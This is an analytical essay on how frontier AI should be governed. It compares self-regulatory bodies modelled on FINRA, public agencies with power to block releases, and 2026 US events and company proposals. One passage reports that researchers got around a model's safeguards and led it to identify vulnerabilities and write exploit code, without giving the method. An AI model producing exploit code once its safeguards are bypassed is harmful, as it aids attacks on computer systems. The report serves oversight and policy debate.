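# Who should govern advanced AI: developers, independent experts and policymakers in proposed governance bodies

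## The three parties and the decisions to be shared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing prose and software, answering scientific questions and carrying out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train frontier models. Most plans to govern these models respond to the worry that someone will use one to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or that a model will act in ways nobody can control.

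What counts as frontier AI changes as models improve, so anyone writing rules for it has to decide which models or companies to cover. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a training threshold of 10²⁶ floating point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. (FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.) Only a handful of models on the market exceed that threshold, and Thomas acknowledges that it measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do. The sponsors of a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, chose company size instead. According to ArcaMax, the bill's duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Since June 2026 the US government has also had its own test, based on how well a model can hack. These tests cover different companies. For example, a start-up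 with an enormous model and no sales yet would meet a compute threshold but not a revenue one.

### What each party brings and lacks

A developer, meaning a company that trains frontier models, knows more about its models than anyone else. Its engineers chose the data and built the safeguards, and they can run the model with the safeguards off. Government testers rely on this knowledge. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators during testing and to supply computing power for the government's research.

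A developer lacks independence when it judges its own models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks before its dispute with the government in June, and that its latest valuation topped $900 billion. Such a company loses money every week that it holds back a finished model. Its managers may sincerely believe the model is safe, but they also have a strong reason to want to believe it.

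Independent experts have relevant technical or scholarly knowledge and no material stake in the developers they judge. They work in universities, non-profit laboratories and testing firms. Nobody elected them, and a developer who dislikes their findings can usually ignore them. They also depend on the developer for access to the model they examine. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate it, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and on one benchmark the fallback rate reached 100%. The article presents testing with or without the safeguards as unsatisfactory, because the public cannot use the model without them and Anthropic can retune them at any time.

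Policymakers, the elected or appointed officials who make and apply rules, have the mandate that experts lack. They can bind a company that disagrees with them, and voters or courts can hold them to account. But they are short of skilled people. The US government has technical staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. However, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a plan for compulsory review before release, warned that the review would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. Thomas says a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to be paid. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump made a related point in September 2026: "It's very hard to have somebody to come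 out and get into these models."

How much this gap matters depends on how many companies the government has to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier laboratories and thought that, at that scale, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. So the shortage may be due as much to pay and budgets as to the difficulty of the work.

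### Five tasks under one word

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* includes norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions in governance. The question of who should govern AI needs a narrower meaning, and five tasks make up most of what the proposals cover. To distinguish these tasks, suppose that a company called Larkspur has trained a model called Heron, which is good at finding flaws in software, and wants to sell it from 1 March.

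1. Setting standards. Somebody has to write down what Heron must not make possible. A committee of engineers from several developers, Larkspur's among them, drafts a rule: a person without training, given 40 hours and the model, must not be able to break into a copy of a hospital's network.
2. Testing the model. A non-profit laboratory recruits 30 volunteers and runs the trial. Two of them get in.
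3. Permitting or blocking the release. The laboratory has produced a number, and someone must still decide what to do about it. An official at a public agency holds Heron back until Larkspur repairs the safeguard that failed.
4. Enforcing the rules. Heron goes on sale in April. In June, inspectors from a body that the industry pays for discover that Larkspur has switched off the monitoring it promised, and they fine the company.
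5. Hearing appeals. Larkspur replies that the inspectors misread its logs. A judge hears the case.

Here five different groups did the five jobs, but the jobs could be divided differently. Larkspur could have run the trial itself, or the agency could have sent its own inspectors. The jobs also affect one another. If the committee had written only that Heron must be "reasonably safe", the laboratory would have largely decided what that meant by choosing what sort of trial to run, before any official saw a result. Thomas finds that the recent proposals for an industry-run regulator give the least detail on the later stages. The proposals roughly agree that the body should set standards for models before deployment, but they do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer contests a finding.

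### Advice, votes and vetoes

Even for a single task, "having a say" can mean very different things. For example, the decision on Heron could go to a nine-person board instead of one official, with four members from developers, three independent experts and two policymakers.

The same three experts have different amounts of power depending on the decision rule. If they may only advise, the other six members decide, and the developers' four members can outvote the two officials. If the experts can vote, they and the officials hold five of the nine votes and can block Heron's release, but it goes ahead if one official sides with the developers. If each expert has a veto, any one of them can block the release even if the other eight members support it.

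A veto lets a board member block a decision but not impose one, so an expert who can block Heron still cannot make the board adopt a stricter standard. The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the board does nothing. If Heron needs the board's approval, a member who blocks the decision keeps the model off the market, but if Larkspur may sell Heron unless the board objects, blocking the decision lets Larkspur sell it.

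Thomas's own plan deliberately mixes these powers. The industry body could advise on which companies count as frontier developers, but the government agency above it would decide, because established companies would gain from defining the category in their own favor. The agency could veto new board members but would not have to confirm each one. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

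### The American summer of 2026

In the spring of 2026, federal review of new models in the United States depended on developers' cooperation. On 5 May the administration announced that CAISI had voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release, according to a briefing by the accounting and consulting firm EY. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

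Under the order, agencies had 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered, with advice from other officials. Under another clause, nothing in the scheme authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

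The administration had considered mandatory reviews and then dropped them, according to Roll Call (2026). Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary process. But he called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent", PBS reported.

The first hard case came before the agencies had built any of this. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had heavy safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar foreigners from both models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.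 Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the directive. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and works with Anthropic on security, so its researchers are hard to class as independent experts. Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that other public models could find the same flaws and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. A senior administration official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest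 AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

It is hard to judge between Anthropic and the official. Anthropic had a lot to lose, the official spoke anonymously, and there was no agreed measure of how serious a bypass must be before a government steps in. Anthropic itself pointed out that this measure was missing and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

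Anthropic executives, including the co-founder Tom Brown, then negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company trained a new filter which, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms, based on a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for "future models" as well as the two covered by the emergency order. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

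While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied and opened a preview on 26 June to roughly 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). The company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but its executives told WIRED, in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, that they could not share details of how officials approved the names. OpenAI objected in its announcement of the preview, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI tested the model, OpenAI's technical staff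 stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model publicly on 9 July.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved that release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the government had given it a green light. A White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that timing was up to the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. Formally, the officials had only given advice. But OpenAI received it about two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so treating the request as optional would have been risky.

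In Anthropic's case, one department blocked the model, enforced the block and then heard the complaint, with no published standard at any stage. Anthropic objected more to this procedure than to the power itself. In its June statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it does so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By July the administration was weighing a plan, which Bessent had helped develop, for an independent regulator reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

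That plan made little progress in the following weeks. A draft executive order for a self-regulatory body circulated inside the administration, but it stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 3 August officials declared the voluntary testing framework final without disclosing the document, the measures or the starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which provides for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally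 binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement.

The three main designs for firmer governance are an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government supervisor, a public agency that can block a release, and government-approved private bodies that compete for developers' business.

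## Supervised self-regulation

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for an industry and enforces them on its own members. In supervised self-regulation, a government agency (the supervisor) approves the rules and can step in when the SRO fails to act. Thomas points out that Congress has used this arrangement for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing. Companies must join the SRO to do business, and they fund it.

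The AI proposals mostly copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### How FINRA works

A US brokerage that wants to sell shares and bonds to the public has to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. Each firm pays FINRA an annual charge that rises with its revenue, plus a fee for every broker it registers.

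FINRA's staff draft its rules. If they want to put restrictions on selling a risky product to retired people, for example, they write a draft, FINRA's board votes on it, and the SEC publishes it for comment before approving or rejecting it. The SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules, although Thomas notes that it seldom edits them.

FINRA's examiners visit Dunmore at least once every four years, and more often if the firm looks risky. If they find brokers pushing the risky product on pensioners anyway, the case will probably end in a settlement, as most such cases do. If Dunmore contests the case, a FINRA hearing panel can fine it, suspend its brokers or expel it, and expulsion would close the business. Dunmore can appeal to a second FINRA panel, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

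The SEC reviews FINRA's rules before they take effect and its penalties after they are imposed. In between, FINRA mostly uses its own judgement, which is why much of the argument about an AI version concerns who would sit on its board.

### Three versions for AI

In June 2026 Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Thomas, a law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office and in technology start-ups, published the most detailed of the three designs at the end of July.

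| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | Thomas's SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives, in unstated numbers | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives, in unstated numbers | Two or three more independent governors than industry governors |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | A levy on companies that provide computing power |
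| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations of training at first, then a test of dangerous capabilities | Scores on benchmarks that the body updates regularly | 10²⁶ operations at first, then a capability test |
| Before release | The developer attests that it followed its own published safety framework | Up to 30 days' review, first voluntary; later, a compulsory pass | A compulsory pass, even for models that only the developer's staff will use |
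| Other powers | Setting standards and overseeing annual audits | Coordinating a slowdown among developers | Auditing developers, ordering extra tests or stricter monitoring |
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, with a veto | Federal oversight, with no agency named | A new agency built from CAISI, which could write rules itself if the SRO did not |

The three plans would differ in how they treat Heron, the imaginary model that is good at finding flaws in software. In FARO's early years, Heron's developer, Larkspur, would publish a safety framework, sign a statement that it had followed the framework, and release the model. Once a year, an outside auditor would check the company's conduct against the framework. If Larkspur had never promised to test Heron against hospital networks, skipping that test would not count as a violation. Google presents this as a stopgap until FARO has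 its own standards, and developers might later have to submit their models to audits against those standards.

Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would test Heron together with federal agencies and the national laboratories. He wants it to eventually develop secret tests, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. At first, Larkspur could decline to hand Heron over. The review would become compulsory once the testing method had proved "effective and robust", but Hassabis does not say who would decide this. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary review but called for a precise roadmap to mandatory rules. The 30-day maximum matches the window that the June executive order already asked developers to offer the government, which *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts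 the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes.

Press accounts describe Hassabis's proposed board in more detail than his essay does. The essay says only that the board "includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". It doesn't specify a majority for any group or mention seats for industry or government. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which draws on an interview with him, describes a majority-independent board that includes winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and members from industry, government and open source. Kahn wrote that AI companies would "presumably" have seats. The interview may well give a fuller picture of what Hassabis wants, but a board that followed the essay's wording could still give developers most of the seats.

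Thomas doubts that Turing Award winners are the right people to govern. In his design, technical staff draft the rules and enforcement staff do the testing and audits, so the governors need judgement and a talent for adversarial oversight. He compares the ideal governor to an activist investor.

The supervisor in Thomas's proposal would have more to do than the one in Google's or Hassabis's. An SRO that has satisfied its legal duties has little reason to write another rule, so Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular topic, set a deadline, and impose its own rule if the response was inadequate. The supervisor could also enforce rules directly against developers and punish the SRO for neglecting its duty. Thomas expects the SRO to examine companies and impose lighter sanctions, while the supervisor reserves its staff for large fines and for suspending models already on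 sale. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

The levy is meant to keep any one developer from threatening to withhold funding. Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates. This probably reduces the developers' leverage, but less than it might seem, because Google is both a developer and one of the largest sellers of computing power.

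Thomas also wants each developer to appoint safety officers, who would sit on a joint committee with direct access to the SRO's board. Officers who sign off on a model's tests might need a licence from the SRO. An engineer who refused to sign off could then turn to a professional body outside the company, and the licence would still be valid at their next job.

Thomas rejects the SEC as supervisor because it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a model's hacking or biological abilities. He would build on CAISI, which is currently unstable. Kahn reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

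### Counting the votes

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Suppose an AI regulator had a board with the same makeup, and its staff proposed a new test that would delay Heron and every similar model by two months.

If all ten industry governors vote against the test and all twelve public governors vote for it, it passes by 12 votes to 10. If one public governor joins the industry side, the vote is 11 to 11, and a tied motion normally fails. If two do, the industry side has 12 votes and can pass rules as well as block them. These counts leave out FINRA's chief executive, who also has a seat and could break the tie.

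This arithmetic depends on industry governors voting as a bloc. FINRA's governors often have reason not to, because small brokerages and Wall Street banks have different interests. In July 2026, FINRA added a small-firm representative to its board and re-elected as chair Scott Curtis, an executive at the brokerage Raymond James (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*). An AI body would have perhaps five large members, all selling much the same product. Although they compete fiercely, a rule that delayed every new model would cost all of them money.

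Thomas tries to protect the board's public majority through its process for choosing new members. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate, who needs separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervisor can then veto the choice. He argues that this process produces independent governors whom the industry respects.

A majority of the ten industry governors is six, so any five of them can block a candidate on a board of 22. If five developers each controlled two industry seats, three developers together could block anyone. They could not force through an ally, because the independent governors can also block candidates. But a candidate whom most developers fear, such as a researcher who has spent years exposing their safety failures, would have almost no chance.

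Thomas also does not say what happens to a seat while the two sides disagree over who should fill it. If independent governors leave when their terms end and the industry blocks their replacements, two vacancies turn a 12–10 independent majority into a 10–10 tie, and a third gives the industry a majority. The member companies elect the industry governors themselves, so independent governors could retaliate only by blocking candidates for independent seats, which would make things worse. A statute could fix this fairly easily by keeping each governor in place until a successor takes over, or by letting the supervisor fill a seat after, say, 90 days.

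Even with that fix, the rule protects governors' independence after they are seated at the expense of independence in their selection. Sitting governors would be hard to intimidate, because only the board could remove them and their terms would run for more than four years. But half the industry governors could block candidates from being seated. If governors could serve a second term, which Thomas leaves open, those who wanted one would also have to keep the industry's goodwill.

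On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it replace its public-majority board with one of 13 to 20 members on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest such board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, so the industry could win any vote 7 to 6 on its own. On the largest, with ten industry governors and nine public ones, the industry could at least force a tie. The industry could also hold a majority on the nominating committee, which Thomas's design puts under independent control.

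FINRA argues that the change would make it more efficient and bring in more expertise from firms of different sizes. It adds that professional staff control enforcement decisions, that its adjudicators are independent, and that the SEC still oversees everything. These safeguards help protect against the industry rigging individual cases, but they offer less protection against weak rules because the board decides which rules go to the SEC.

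### The record in finance, electricity and nuclear power

FINRA's public majority on its board resulted from a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares and found that dealers almost never quoted 70 of them in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense, and suggested that the dealers were colluding. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the market adequately and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulation. The SEC's order imposed 14 undertakings, including public representation on the board, as Bureaucracy Times recounts. FINRA now replies that this particular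 conflict ended when NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006.

More recent complaints are about leniency. After FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it applied the label to no firm in the first year. According to Kahn, SLCG Economic Consulting used public records to count at least 13 firms that should have received it. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it has some interest in a high count, but that can't easily explain the gap between 13 and zero. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* describes FINRA as open to changes that would make it easier for firms to earn credit for cooperating.

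*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, is probably the best large study of the brokers themselves. It examines the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half lost their jobs after the misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. This is an unimpressive result for a regulator that can bar people from the industry, but it does not show that a government agency would have done better, because nobody compared the two. The study was also possible only because these records are public.

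Overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the companies that run the electricity grid. NERC began as a voluntary body. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and the joint investigation found that grid operators had violated several of NERC's voluntary standards. Congress did not provide for compulsory standards until 2005, after the blackout, and the first took effect in 2007. Hassabis's plan would also begin with voluntary standards and later make them compulsory.

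NERC's trustees come from outside the companies it regulates, so its board is formally more independent than FINRA's. But the industry votes on the standards, and a draft normally needs a two-thirds majority in a weighted ballot to reach the trustees. After a freeze disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that operators prepare their plants for winter, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut off power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved compulsory cold-weather standards that August, ten years after the staff recommendation. Thomas points out that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter but cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response, a weakness that may have contributed to the delay. He tries to address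 it by setting the SRO a deadline and having the government make the rule if the SRO misses it.

Nuclear power is the most encouraging case, although its industry body is not strictly an SRO. Nuclear operators founded that body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO cannot fine anyone, and a public agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separately licenses and inspects the plants. About every two years, INPO sends a team of inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives hear one another's grades in private, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

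Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it largely a success. Every operator believed that one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. But peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the public regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that staff had been sleeping on duty.

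American reactors generated about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have generated around 90% since the early 2000s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. These percentages measure reliability more directly than safety, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in a 2012 study that deregulation and consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance.

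INPO's method may also be hard to copy in AI. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had their own territories and lost nothing by telling another company how to run a reactor more safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be giving away trade secrets. As with nuclear operators, though, trouble at one developer can to some extent affect the others. Within about two weeks of the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026, the White House was asking OpenAI to limit its next model. Thomas expects rivalry to help, because some developer will always gain from strict enforcement of a given rule against the others. Rivalry could equally lead developers to be lenient with one another, since each knows that its own model will come up for review within months.

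In all three industries, the private body did better when a public regulator could act independently of it. The shutdown at Peach Bottom and the SEC's order against NASD both came from government agencies with their own legal powers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, similarly concludes that an SRO may have a limited role, but public oversight must stay in place.

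### Whether an agency could have the same advantages

Supporters of an SRO say it can pay high salaries, draw on industry money and write rules quickly. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same advantages by exempting it from civil service pay scales and the usual rulemaking timetable, funding it through charges on the industry, and putting industry experts on its technical committees. He thinks Congress never will in practice, because it has never given these features to a direct regulator but has repeatedly given them to SROs.

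This claim is too strong when applied to each feature separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself through charges to those banks and pays its staff outside the ordinary civil service scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The claim holds up better for the features combined, and no federal regulator pays its engineers anything close to $1 million a year.

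There is also a halfway option, which Google lists among its precedents without dwelling on the difference. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. It is a private non-profit corporation, lives on fees and sets its own salaries. But the SEC appoints its members, and the audit firms elect none of them. So an AI regulator could have industry money and competitive pay without giving developers a single vote. (Google's list also includes the American Medical Association, an odd choice, since state medical boards license and discipline doctors.)

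In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court allowed the president to remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas argues that an SRO's private board would be outside the president's control and so could keep frontier AI rules steady from one administration to the next. The argument has some force, but the supervisor he proposes would still answer to the president, and it would approve every rule and the budget and could veto new governors. A president who disliked the SRO could therefore withhold its budget or delay its rules without firing anyone. Giving a private board more freedom than this raises a constitutional problem, which Kevin Frazier discusses in a paper that Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises.

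### The Treasury-backed plan and the September accord

For a few weeks in July 2026, an American AI SRO looked likely. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Kahn reported that even David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who usually opposes anything like a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

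The plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop had by then reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The administration has not published the plan, which is known only through unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They said it would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards, according to Claims Journal. Banks might have acted as a check on the developers, because they are obvious targets for a model that can break into computer systems and so have their own reasons to want strict rules. But the reports left open who would pay for the body, what tests it would run, and what the SEC would do about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that were not yet publicly traded. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July article from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that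 such design choices would determine whether the regulator worked.

Two people who had seen the draft executive order told The Information that it called for a self-regulatory organization covering companies that make state-of-the-art models. The order then stalled, and the administration had not issued it by early December 2026.

An order could have built only part of the structure in any case. Thomas thinks that compulsory membership, binding rules and an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation need a statute. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could start a provisional body under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from developers that ignored the body's standards.

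The White House took a lighter approach. In early August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and the meeting produced the voluntary testing framework whose text officials kept secret. Smaller AI laboratories were unhappy, according to the headline of Nolan's (2026) Fortune article on the meeting, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They had some reason to be unhappy if their largest competitors knew rules that they could not read.

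The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published and called "morally binding", dates from 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

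Those meetings are the nearest thing to an SRO that the United States has for frontier AI, but they have no public governors or supervisor. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks declared the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Amodei had already asked for something much stronger, a public agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models.

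## A public agency with power to block a release

Amodei and others want a public agency to decide whether a frontier AI model can be released, using evidence from developers and independent experts. The US aviation regulator has a similar role. It must certify each new type of airliner before the airliner can carry passengers, and the manufacturer supplies most of the test data. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans that would give an agency a large role, though neither plan goes as far as aviation law.

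### Anthropic's framework

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious incidents within 15 days. They would also hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it.

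*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's position as support for a new agency with explicit power to test frontier models and block their release. That summary also draws on Amodei's September essay about slowing AI development, whereas the June framework is more tentative. In the framework, Anthropic writes that governments should "ultimately" have a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and lists options for doing so. It hopes that an agency will one day be able to do the evaluators' work itself, but until then the agency would mostly read reports written by others.

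The agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to sue for every remedy and barring it from acting on its own assessment of a risk.

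That last restriction could prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. Suppose Larkspur puts Heron on sale, and the evaluator it hired concludes that the risk is acceptable. An official at the agency reads the same evidence and thinks Heron could help an amateur shut down a hospital. If the evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access, the official can do nothing. The most important judgement then belongs to someone Larkspur chose and paid. Anthropic recognises this weakness and would partly address it by assigning some evaluators at random.

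The framework calls for regular evaluations but doesn't tie them to each release, so Heron could be on sale for months before anyone outside Larkspur reviewed it. A ban on "further" models would then stop Heron's successor but leave Heron on the market.

### OpenAI's blueprint and CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI. Congress would make the office permanent, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Hiring rules like those Congress wrote for the government's semiconductor programme would let CAISI recruit quickly and at competitive pay, and it would have access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release.

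CAISI could not stop a release under this plan. OpenAI writes that CAISI's role should be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it was short of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Pielemeier and colleagues, working from two other OpenAI documents, found that the company had not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt releases, but OpenAI had already done so in the blueprint in June.

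So if CAISI found that two of 30 untrained volunteers could break into a hospital network with Heron, Larkspur could publish the finding with a paragraph on why it considered the risk acceptable, and start selling the next day. Bad publicity or the fear of lawsuits might stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm is the part of the plan that would give the other duties consequences. But OpenAI states only the principle that the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and grant no blanket immunity. Someone would still have to decide who could sue Larkspur and what they would have to prove.

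The blueprint would leave release decisions with developers, which fits poorly with OpenAI's own case for regulation. The company argues that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. A defender could reply that Congress would be choosing, democratically, to leave these decisions with developers. Even so, every release of a stronger model affects the pace, and under the blueprint the model's developer alone would decide whether to release it.

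OpenAI also wants civilian scientists at CAISI to do the testing that President Trump's June order gave to the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). A civilian office can more easily publish its methods and results, which would help outsiders check whether it treats all developers the same way.

### Three proposals in Congress

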